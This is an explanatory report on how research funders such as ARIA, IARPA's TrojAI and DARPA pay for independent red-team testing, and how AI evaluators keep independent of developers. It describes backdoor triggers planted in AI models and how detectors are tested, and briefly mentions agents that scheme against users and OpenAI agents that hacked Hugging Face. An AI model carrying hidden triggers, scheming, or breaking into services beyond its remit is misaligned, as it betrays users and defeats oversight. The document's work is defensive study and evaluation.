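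ARIA next cancelled the second phase of applications, announcing in 2026 that it would not open the planned call. It had designed this part of the programme on the assumption that developers might keep the most dangerous models off the open market, and that a gatekeeper would then give industry a safe way to use them. But developers had released very capable models. ARIA let all the first-phase projects run to their planned end and considered extensions for a few exceptional teams. One first-phase team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and was already working with industrial partners.

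Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Ammann succeeded him as programme director. Under her May 2026 thesis, ARIA moved the £18m to tooling to broaden the toolkit and finish it sooner. An early international consensus in favour of gatekeepers had come to look unlikely, so she gave up on it and made society's resilience the new aim. The remaining applications money would go to cybersecurity first.

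Cybersecurity has a precedent in HACMS, a DARPA programme in which engineers built software components with mathematical proofs of correctness. The components withstood red-team attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. But the labour of proving software correct grew quickly with the size of the system, and Ammann is betting that AI can now do most of it. Dalrymple had given another reason, which is that results come back faster in information technology than in physical industries. Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, led HACMS, so she knows the method's strengths and limits well, though she may also be more inclined than most to believe in it.

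Teams in the current cybersecurity call will work in eight-week cycles, which are very short for research but suit a programme that events have already made out of date once. A separate red team will attack what the teams build. ARIA reviews applications in quarterly batches.

### How quickly ARIA changed course

ARIA abandoned a plan for almost a third of the programme's budget after one conversation and one call. A conventional funder that had announced an £18m competition would probably have finished it, if only because cancelling looks like admitting a mistake. The first phase had cost at most £1m, a small sum for the chance to reconsider before spending £18m. Dalrymple credits ARIA with backing directors who want to change plans before they have all the information. Not needing a government department's approval to move the money also helped.

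Still, ARIA stopped a competition, which is much easier than stopping a project, because it had not chosen a winner and had no staff to dismiss. The first-phase planning grants were finished or nearly finished, and when ARIA later dropped the second applications phase, it again left existing projects alone. The case is good evidence for committing money in phases, but it is weak evidence of whether ARIA would end a large project halfway through, when the team and its director have both invested two years in it.

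ARIA took longer to start new work than to stop existing work. It had fully funded the tooling work by May 2026, but the first cybersecurity call stayed open until 1 July, and ARIA had not named the winners by mid-November. The programme ends at the end of 2027, so these teams will have little more than a year. Giving more money to an existing part of the programme was evidently quicker than building a new one.

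The change was also more disruptive than cancelling one of several independent grants would have been, because the parts of the programme depended on each other. Without the machine-learning organisation, the tooling teams lost the intended first user and maintainer of their software. Ammann's thesis now lists maintenance after the programme ends among its open questions.

### Whether the new course is better

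Nobody can compare the new plan with the old one, because the £18m organisation was never set up. Dalrymple's forecast about AI companies is easier to check, and it looks right at least in part. ARIA cites MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Companies already have strong reasons to make models better at writing and checking software, so paying a new non-profit £18m to try to keep up with them would have been a poor use of public money.

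Companies have less reason to supply other things the organisation was meant to provide. One was a controller that hands over to a simpler, safer backup whenever it can't prove that its next action is safe. Another was the organisation itself, with a board and security rules that ARIA hoped would set a new standard for developing dangerous technology. The new thesis includes the question of how institutions should govern such tools, but it doesn't replace the experiment of running such an institution. ARIA may have been right to give this up, although faster AI progress seems to make well-governed organisations more valuable.

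Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits mission-oriented research on early-stage technologies, in fields where the existing system of innovation works badly. On that view, adapting frontier models no longer suited ARIA by 2025, because some of the world's richest companies were already doing it. Proof tools that many AI agents can share fit much better. This is a decent argument for ARIA's new choice of problem, but it doesn't show whether the toolkit will work.

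The public account of the decision also comes entirely from those who made it. Dalrymple expected to reject every applicant, and says this was because the work was becoming less valuable. Weak applications would have led him to expect the same thing. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed, and cannot use freedom of information law to find out.

One programme's result can't show whether ARIA was right to change course, though supporters will credit the change if the toolkit succeeds and critics will blame it if the toolkit fails. As Fuchs (2019) points out, one success can justify many failures in high-risk research, and researchers have not yet managed a large-scale test of such agencies' effects.

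### What the cancellation cost applicants

An application for the £18m was 30 to 50 pages long. ARIA asked for a research plan, a legal structure, a board, a recruitment strategy and credible promises of at least £3.6m from other funders, conditional on ARIA's award. Ideally, applicants would also include letters from people who had agreed to join if the bid won.

ARIA's first phase gives an idea of how much work it took to prepare a bid. One or two people working for three and a half months is 3.5 to 7 person-months of skilled labour per team. Five unfunded teams doing the same work would have spent 17.5 to 35 person-months in total. ARIA paid its first-phase teams for this work, but anyone else who prepared a bid did so at their own expense.

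If ARIA had read every proposal and rejected them all, as Dalrymple expected, applicants would have done the same work and then waited until 17 November for the answer, so stopping early did not cause most of their loss. The more reasonable complaint is that ARIA opened the competition at all. Dalrymple based his decision on a trend across four or five models over 12 months, and part of that trend was already visible in June. Reviewing the plan critically then, before applicants began looking for £3.6m, would have saved them a summer of work.

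The machine-learning applicants also had no obvious way to compete for the £18m once ARIA had moved it. ARIA's list of past calls shows no new tooling competition after the change, so the money may well have gone to teams the agency already funded. That would have been quick, and perhaps the best use of the money, but teams that had spent months on a bid could reasonably feel unfairly treated.

Cancellations also discourage teams from entering later competitions. If a team puts its chance of winning at one in five, and then comes to think that the funder cancels half of its competitions, its estimate falls to one in ten. Some good teams will then not apply, especially those with other offers. In the cybersecurity call, ARIA at least warns applicants that it may make no awards in a given cycle, and may pause the call or close it early. A funder that wants the freedom to cancel could also ask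 for a few pages first, and pay shortlisted teams to write the remaining forty pages.

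## How programmes pay for independent testing

Programme managers need evidence to decide whether to continue or stop a project, but a team's own tests tend to overstate how well its work performs, even when everyone is honest. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a lie detector, each on 100 new examples, and every version has a true accuracy of 70%. Through luck alone, the best version will probably score about 79%. The team will naturally report that version, and if the target is 80%, its manager will think the project has almost reached it.

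Programme-manager agencies often pay one set of teams to build systems and another to test them. The testers use examples the builders have never seen, so a version that scored well by luck has to score well again.

### A hidden test, step by step

The most detailed record of this practice in AI comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. Starting in 2020, its teams tried to detect trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in an AI model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a trojan might read every road sign correctly except those with a certain mark on them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the testing worked.

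The testers first need a metric. For detection, one of TrojAI's main metrics was the chance that a detector finds a randomly chosen trojaned model more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Later rounds also asked teams to remove trojans, for which the programme devised a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the trigger's effect removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

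If a trigger worked 96% of the time before treatment and 12% afterwards, the team has removed 87.5% of its effect. If the model's normal accuracy fell from 90% to 81%, the team has kept 90% of that accuracy. Fidelity is then 0.875 × 0.9, or about 0.79. Multiplying the two shares prevents a team from getting a perfect score by ruining the model's normal accuracy.

Testers also need data hidden from the teams they test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. Most rounds had three sets. Teams received the training set, NIST kept the test set and told teams only their scores, and a "holdout" set was used to check the best entries. The holdout set was necessary because a team that submits many entries can learn about the test set from its scores. NIST also limited how often teams could submit.

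Teams sent NIST their detectors as self-contained software packages, and NIST ran them on machines with no internet connection. IARPA wanted detectors that worked automatically. Sending the hidden models to the teams would have been easier, but researchers could then have examined the models by hand.

Testers should not compete with the teams they test. In TrojAI, contracted research teams built the detectors, while NIST worked on the tests with two university-run research centres and a national laboratory. A tester with its own detector would be tempted to choose models that its detector handled well.

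The programme then repeated the test in rounds that were meant to get harder, using 27 sets of models in all. It began with image recognition and moved on to language, cybersecurity and agents that learn by trial and error. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard and released the training sets so that outsiders could take part, although fewer did than hoped.

### What TrojAI's hidden data revealed

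In the fourth round, one group's early detectors did very well on the public models but badly on the hidden ones. The group's next version did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the round. From the public results alone, the detector would have seemed to be getting worse.

Teams did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they do not seem to have learned the test set by submitting repeatedly. But they did specialise in the round they were trying to pass. When the testers ran detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, some of the best entries in one round did poorly in the others. Some teams' later detectors did better on older rounds, but Reese and colleagues still list overfitting as a constant problem.

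The common software format also let the testers combine detectors from rival teams, and these combinations performed better than those made from a single team's detectors. Independent grant-holders would rarely produce software that can be combined so easily.

The results for large language models are much weaker. The first such round had only 12 test models, because each was so large. Its 24 models took up 305 gigabytes, while the 1,392 models in a 2020 image round took up 223. Four teams' detectors got perfect scores, but a detector that classifies all 12 test models correctly could plausibly still have a true error rate as high as 22%. The testers then tried these detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as guessing.

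Reese and colleagues judge that TrojAI achieved its core objectives. Reese managed the programme and his co-authors worked on it, so their judgement is weaker evidence than their data. But the testing showed where the detectors failed, which is what a funder should want from it. Reese and colleagues also conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a trojan completely, and that the problem remains unsolved for today's largest models.

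### HACMS, before and after

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012, tested mathematically proven software against human attackers. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reported demonstrations that year on a small quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter.

Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that all the researchers could work on the quadcopter, but only Boeing's engineers had access to the helicopter. The researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter, so Boeing could benefit from the research without opening its design to every team.

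A red team of professional hackers attacked the helicopter before the defenders, called the blue team, improved its software. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune. According to DARPA, the red team quickly got in and took over the flight-control computer. After the changes, the red team had six weeks to try again and failed. The U.S. Army's *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* confirms that the same red team made both attacks. This makes the comparison stronger, since a new team might have failed only because it was less skilled.

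*The HACMS program*, a 2017 paper by Fisher and colleagues, adds that the programme assumed attackers knew everything about the system, including its source code. A failed attack is more reassuring when the attackers have that knowledge than when they start with none. But the programme also assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers could not physically access the machine. A member of the Rockwell Collins team told Aviation Today that the team had proved its systems had no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. This overstates the result, because a proof covers only the specified properties, under the stated assumptions.

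The test also could not separate the effect of the proofs from that of the new design. Hackers at the DEF CON security conference later tried and failed to take over the quadcopter. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes this to a design that kept the aircraft's functions strictly separate, so breaking into the camera software did not give access to the controls. To measure what the proofs added, DARPA would have needed to test a third version with the same separation but no proofs.

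### GARD and SABER pay for the means of testing

DARPA started its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) around 2020 to deal with inputs altered to fool a model. By then, self-testing had already failed badly in machine learning. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against such inputs, all from papers newly accepted by a leading conference, and broke six completely and one partly. The inventors had tested their own defences mostly against attacks that were not designed to beat them.

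GARD funded new defences and better ways to test them. In 2021 it released Armory, a testbed from the contractor Two Six Technologies that runs the same attacks against different defences. It also supported a set of test photographs from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and IBM's toolbox of attacks and defences. Any researcher can download these tools and attack someone else's defence, so a programme can encourage independent testing without paying for every test. But nobody has to use the tools, and inventors can still choose attacks that their own defence survives.

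The main product of DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is teams of testers, which it funds to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones that others have already developed. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. DARPA wants to know which attacks would work in the field.

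The programme is due to last 24 months. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* sets out four stages: four months of planning, nine months of exercises on ground vehicles, nine months of exercises on drones, and about two months to write up the lessons. The early exercises measure how well attackers and defenders perform, so that DARPA can later check whether its red team has improved.

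DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the agency will combine the winning bidders into one red team, so a company with a single speciality can compete. DARPA will also give testers different amounts of information about the systems, to examine the effect of access. This may be SABER's most useful experiment for civilian evaluators. If testers with little information miss most of the faults, a developer that offers only limited access is not having its system tested thoroughly.

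SABER is still at an early stage. Proposals were due in May 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9m contract for BAE Systems in February 2026, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract worth $4m in May. If Kitware's contract began around then, it will run until 2028. DARPA may keep many of the findings secret because they concern weaknesses in military vehicles.

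### ARIA's blue and red teams

ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call, which followed the change of course in *Safeguarded AI*, funds both building and testing through one £20m competition. ARIA plans to give three to six blue teams about £2.5m to £3.5m each to build software with machine-checked proofs. One red team will get £2m to £3m to attack all the blue teams' software. Any organisation may apply for both roles, but ARIA will not appoint the same one to both.

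Each eight-week cycle gives the blue teams six weeks to build, the red team one week to attack, and everyone a week to review the results and choose the next target. The red team can watch the blue teams' work throughout, so it can prepare in advance. ARIA recognises that a system can be unsafe even when its proof is correct, because the specification may be incomplete or the list of threats may leave out a realistic attack. It therefore wants the red team to test these assumptions as well as the code.

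Blue teams get research funding, while the red team gets a service contract with payments tied to each cycle. The red team can reasonably promise a thorough attack and a report that includes failed attempts. If the fee is the same whatever it finds, it has no financial reason to exaggerate a fault.

The red team's budget looks small. ARIA's original timetable ran from September 2026 to November 2027, which allows about seven cycles. With five blue teams, that means about 35 attacks at roughly £57,000 to £86,000 each, while a blue team with £3m would spend about £430,000 per cycle. The red team must also attack up to five different systems in the same week, whereas the HACMS red team had six weeks for the helicopter. AI tools may make up some of the difference, but one week without a successful attack is weak evidence of security. ARIA could cheaply get stronger evidence by giving the red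 team a longer final test of the two or three most important components.

### Prizes and bounties

HACMS and ARIA's call pay testers for their effort. A funder can instead pay only for results, through a prize or through a bounty for each valid finding, such as a newly discovered fault.

| Arrangement | What triggers payment | Who loses if the work fails | Who can afford to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
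| Research grant | Doing the proposed research | Mostly the funder | Anyone who convinces the reviewers |
| Testing contract | Doing the agreed tests | Mostly the funder | Firms and laboratories with a record of such work |
| Bounty | Each valid finding | The searcher | People with spare time and cheap equipment |
| Prize | Reaching the goal first or best | The competitors | Teams with savings or backers |

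A prize can favour large companies even when anyone can enter, because they can spread the risk over several contests. Suppose a prize is worth £1m, entering costs £150,000, and one of the competitors is sure to win. With five equally good teams, each would win £200,000 on average and might enter, but each also has an 80% chance of losing its £150,000, which could bankrupt a small evaluation company. A seventh team would reduce the average to about £143,000, less than the cost of entering, so it should stay out.

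DARPA reduced this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair software faults without human help. It gave seven small companies $1m each to take part and seven semi-finalists $2m each in 2024. The top three teams in the August 2025 final shared $8.5m. These awards total $29.5m, and DARPA had committed 71% of that before the final, so the contest worked much like a programme that pays in phases.

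In the final, the organisers planted 63 faults, of which the teams' systems found 54 and repaired 43. The systems also found 18 real faults that the organisers had not planted. DARPA had first reported 70 planted faults, and correcting the number to 63 raised the share found from 77% to 86%. Hidden test data can contain mistakes, and outsiders will struggle to spot them unless the funder releases the data afterwards, as DARPA promised to do.

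The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $5m to $20m inspection prize, which has no deadline, is much harder to judge. The inspections are to be "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted", meaning that rival laboratories help with them. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5m, and will add one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5m. If others give $10m, the total reaches $20m.

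Even $20m is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's operating expenses last year, so the money is unlikely to persuade a large developer to admit a rival's staff. It could matter more to a non-profit that tries to broker an agreement. But that non-profit might negotiate for a year and get nothing because one laboratory's lawyers refuse, so the fund's willingness to consider ordinary grants is important.

Two laboratories could also agree on the questions before a friendly visit and call it an inspection. The fund could prevent this with detailed rules, but competitors would then look for the easiest visit that meets them. If the fund relied on a judge's discretion instead, an honest team could do the work and still lose. The fund lets teams request an eligibility check in advance, which is a sensible compromise.

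Bounties are a good addition to a contract for systematic testing but a poor substitute, because the funder usually learns little when nobody finds a fault. The funder pays nothing in that case, so testers have no reason to record what they tried. A flat payment per fault also rewards people for reporting many trivial ones, so funders usually pay more for serious faults.

A funder can also award retroactive prizes for completed work. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept human correction, paid $75,000 in these prizes between July and September 2026. The judges took little risk because they could read the finished work, but a researcher who needed money to begin could not have waited for a prize. The fund also gave $132,000 in ordinary grants to eight of more than 100 applicants.

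### When the test falls behind, or the testers can't get in

A funder that fixes its metric at the start of a programme may end up measuring progress on an outdated problem. IARPA designed TrojAI in 2019, when image recognition was the natural place to begin. The programme could start work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. The detectors improved, but the problem grew faster. By the end, the programme's largest test models had about nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading commercial models.

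Repeated rounds let testers replace a test that has become too easy or irrelevant, but changing the test makes progress harder to measure. If a team scores 80% in one round and 70% in the next, its detector may be worse or the test may be harder. Testers can check by running old detectors on new data and new detectors on old data, as TrojAI's testers did, but this takes a lot of computing and works only if the teams' software still runs.

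Access is a harder problem, because testers usually don't own what they want to test. TrojAI avoided it by training its own models, so its results are limited evidence about any particular company's product. HACMS needed Boeing's cooperation. ARIA can make access a condition of funding, but a funder can't use this condition to get access from a developer that doesn't need its money. Access is easier when the developer pays for the test, but the testers may then be less independent.

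### How a grant programme could buy the same separation

The method doesn't require a programme manager. A grant programme with £5m for ten projects of £500,000 could instead fund nine and spend the remaining £500,000 on a testing team. The gain would match the value of the tenth project if testing made the other nine about 11% more valuable on average, which seems achievable when builders have been testing their own work. The funder would appoint the testers before the call opens, publish the metric and some practice data with the call, and require each winner to submit its software for testing twice.

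In CASP, a well-known biology contest held every two years since 1994, researchers predict the shapes of proteins whose structures other scientists have worked out but not yet published. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with those structures. Most entrants have their own funding, and the US National Institutes of Health has long supported the organisers with grants. In 2020, the contest gave the field credible evidence of the success of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system.

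Grant programmes seldom pay for a common independent test because their projects are rarely comparable. CASP works because all its entrants predict protein structures. If nine AI safety teams each choose their own question, one may produce a detector, another a theory and a third a survey of users, and no single test will suit all three. Requiring a shared metric would take away the freedom that is the main advantage of a grant. Common tests therefore suit narrow calls for tools much better than open calls for ideas.

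Testing proposals also do badly in ordinary peer review. Maintaining a server and checking other people's software for three years looks less original than building a new detector, and it will probably lead to fewer papers. The testers' value depends on which builders win, but reviewers usually score each proposal separately. A funder would do better to buy the testing under a separate contract, as ARIA does, than to hope a good testing team wins a grant.

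Finally, someone has to act on the results. A typical grant programme has already committed its money when the first scores come in, and no one has the job of moving it from a failing detector to a promising one. The funder could still publish the scores and consider them when the teams next apply. That would cost almost nothing and give researchers a reason to care about the test, without letting the funder direct their work.

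## How evaluators stay independent of the companies they test

An outside testing team has no sales to protect, but it may still depend on the company whose model it tests. The company may pay for the evaluation. It almost always supplies the model, and it often provides free computing to run the tests. It may also fund the research field in which the evaluator's staff will look for their next grants and jobs.

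Payment can bias a test even if the developer never asks for a favourable result. Suppose a small firm evaluates models for four developers, each of which pays £500,000 a year and would normally stay for three more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing one of them by 30 percentage points, writing it costs the firm an expected £450,000 in revenue. The firm could spend less time on the attack most likely to work and still sincerely believe that its test was fair.

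An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer for access to its models. A developer that dislikes a report can give the evaluator less time with its next model, or no access at all.

### Refusing payment

METR has one of the strictest funding policies among AI evaluators. It relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and turns down gifts from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for assessing the risks of companies' models.

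As an exception to the policy, developers give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they charge for the text a model reads and writes. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It would otherwise have to raise money to buy them, so it still depends on the companies to some extent.

Refusing payment is also expensive. METR has to judge developers' increasingly complex arguments that their models are safe, so it needs people who understand the latest research. Its founder, Beth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with the developers to hire them. Donors cover the extra cost, so a six-person start-up without such donors could not copy the policy.

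Developers have nevertheless given METR more access over time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes an earlier period of informal trials, when METR had some non-public access and compute credits but no formal commitments from companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review confidential evidence for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026.

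METR has also published work on subjects that a developer might prefer to avoid. In August 2026 it released an investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is some evidence that METR's need for access has not silenced it. But outsiders see only what METR publishes, so they cannot tell whether it softened a sentence or chose an easier question to keep a company's cooperation.

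### Disclosure and the right to publish

An evaluator that accepts company money can at least disclose it. The research group Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page, including $22.7m from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

In November 2024, Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. A month later, OpenAI announced a record score on it, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open. Readers needed this information to judge how much to trust the score, though it does not show that OpenAI cheated.

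Disclosing who paid for a test has a limited effect, because readers who learn that the developer paid still do not know how far to discount the result. Disclosure works best when the developer also agrees, before the evaluator sees any results, that the evaluator has the right to publish them.

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. If METR finds a serious weakness in a company's monitoring, the company cannot make METR write that the monitoring is good, but it can stop METR from publishing the details that would convince a sceptic. METR could partly fix this by stating, for each company, what kind of evidence it had to leave out and whether that evidence would make readers more or less worried.

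Some secrecy is necessary, since a published weakness may help an attacker and developers would share much less with an evaluator that could not keep secrets. METR sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

### The Alignment Project

A company can also put money into a shared fund and let someone else choose the recipients. The largest fund of this kind in AI safety is the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. It pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control.

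The Institute launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15m. The early backers included British and Canadian public bodies, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which supplies computing. OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several private funders joined by February 2026, bringing the total to more than £27m. OpenAI contributed £5.6m, about a fifth of the total and almost half of the new money.

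Researchers sent in more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. Awards typically range from £50,000 to £1m and average about £450,000. At that average, OpenAI's contribution would pay for around 12 projects.

Under the AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first sent a short expression of interest. Experts called research sponsors reviewed these, then spent up to four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its plan and budget. A separate panel assessed the full proposals. Sponsors could not sit on it because they might have argued for the teams they had helped. After the award, a sponsor typically holds monthly calls with the team, which gives grant-holders some of the attention they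 would get from a programme manager.

The guidance also lets each funder in the coalition "review and score applications according to their own criteria". A company could in principle use this rule to keep its share of the money away from research it disliked. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects the fund can afford. This is fairly easy to believe, because OpenAI announced the grant in February 2026, four months after the deadline for full proposals, which was too late to shape the call or discourage anyone from applying. Anthropic and Amazon joined before the call opened, so the timing does not rule out such influence from them.

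Evaluators' right to publish is less secure. The AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that any restrictions on publishing would depend on the project and the source of its money. Grant-holders own their inventions, but the fund gets a free licence that it can pass on to others. For-profit companies may receive equity investment instead of a grant. This brings back some of the conflict of interest that a common fund is supposed to remove, because an investor in a testing start-up wants it to win customers, and those customers are likely to be developers.

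Some of the fund's advisers have ties to AI companies or grant recipients. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists seven members of the advisory board. One works for Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants, to develop an AI system that is safe by design. The Institute considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. Excluding everyone with such ties would make it hard to find advisers who know the subject, but the Institute should say which advisers stepped aside from which decisions.

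These ties matter less for some projects than for others. One grant supports economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Another supports physicists at Stanford who want to make model training more predictable. Neither project evaluates an OpenAI product, so OpenAI has little reason to want a particular result. It would have a strong reason if the fund paid for a safety test of its next model.

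The Institute itself runs such tests and relies on developers for early access to their models. It now also relies on some of them for part of the money in its best-known grant fund. That money goes to researchers, not the Institute's staff, which helps protect its independence, but a developer angry about a bad test result could leave the fund as well as withhold its models.

In February 2026 the government said that a second round of the fund would open in the summer. The AI Security Institute now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grant programmes.

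### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is older and smaller. Its money came from the four companies that founded the Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, originally ran the fund, which put an outside organisation between the companies and the researchers. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over running it.

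The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients in December 2025, chosen from over 100 proposals. They shared more than $5m. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois is evaluating agents' ability to mount cyberattacks.

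| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | July 2025 | October 2023 |
| Size | Over £27m | Over $10m |
| AI companies contributing | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Run by | AI Security Institute | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum |
| Latest awards announced | 60 projects, February 2026 | 11 recipients, December 2025 |
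| What comes next | A similar round is unlikely in 2026 | Narrow projects on "urgent bottlenecks" |

The AI Safety Fund needs an outside administrator more than the Alignment Project does, because several of its grants pay for capability tests of the kind of product the companies make. Since Meridian closed, an industry body has managed money for research that could embarrass its own members. Several of the recipients are well-respected evaluators, so the body has not necessarily chosen badly. But outside administration depended on one non-profit staying in business, and the companies could easily have protected it by naming a second outside administrator in advance.

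Some companies choose which outside researchers to fund. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives outside researchers stipends, access to its models and technical support, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Mercor, which sells data for training AI models, has promised $5m for safety research. Manifund reports that start-ups can apply only if they do not sell training data, so Mercor will not fund its competitors. The rule is understandable for a business, but it shows how a company's interests can affect who gets research money.

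### The interests of other funders

Philanthropic funding can create conflicts of interest too. Suppose a foundation owns shares in a company that sells safety tests and also funds a campaign to make such tests compulsory. If the campaign succeeds, the foundation's shares will rise.

On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it and Good Ventures will, by default, keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. Coefficient wants its funding for AI policy to be independent of any financial interest in companies that the policy would affect. The foundation says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will eventually be worth.

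The arrangement removes most of the conflict, but a small part remains because Coefficient already funds the same charity. If the charity gets $50m from the shares, Coefficient could give it $50m less in cash and spend the money on something else. A promise by Coefficient not to reduce its other grants to the charity would remove the remaining conflict.

Donors to evaluators may also hold stakes in AI companies from earlier investments. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the foundation now called Macroscopic took part. They may have sold or given away their shares since then. METR lists Schmidt Sciences and recommendations from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support, so even an evaluator that refuses all company money may be funded by donors who have profited, or could still profit, from a company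 it tests. Astralis, another foundation that supports METR, goes further than most by refusing money from governments, major AI companies and those companies' employees.

Nvidia's $250m pledge of compute for British research, made on 13 October 2026, creates a different conflict of interest. Nvidia earns most of its money from selling chips to developers, so it has less at stake than OpenAI in whether a particular model passes a test, but a great deal at stake in research on limiting how many chips developers can use or on building chips that report their location. Researchers who depend on Nvidia's machines might avoid those subjects. An independent panel could allocate the computing time without letting Nvidia see or veto applications.

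### The Gujarat audit experiment

There is little evidence about how well any of these safeguards works in AI, though most sound sensible. The strongest evidence on paying auditors comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan.

Since 1996, a court order had required Gujarat's more polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Over two years, economists and the regulator ran an experiment with 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one.

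The new system changed three things:

- The regulator assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so no factory could reward or punish its own auditor.
- Technicians from another agency revisited some factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.

In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those of the technicians.

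Technicians also repeated measurements at some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as we would expect if they were making up numbers that would pass.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a factory met a standard when it didn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives caused the dishonesty.

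The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme cases.

Factories were assigned at random, so this is strong evidence that the whole package worked. Because every factory in the new system got all of it, we cannot tell which part mattered most. A funder that copied only the central pool could not count on the same result.

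### Which parts carry over to AI

The central pool is the easiest part to copy. Developers would pay into it according to their size, and an independent body would pay the evaluators. Several rival developers have already contributed to a shared fund, the Alignment Project, although voluntarily and mostly for theoretical research. If the body paid the same fee whatever the result, the firm in the earlier example would no longer lose £450,000 by writing a harsh report.

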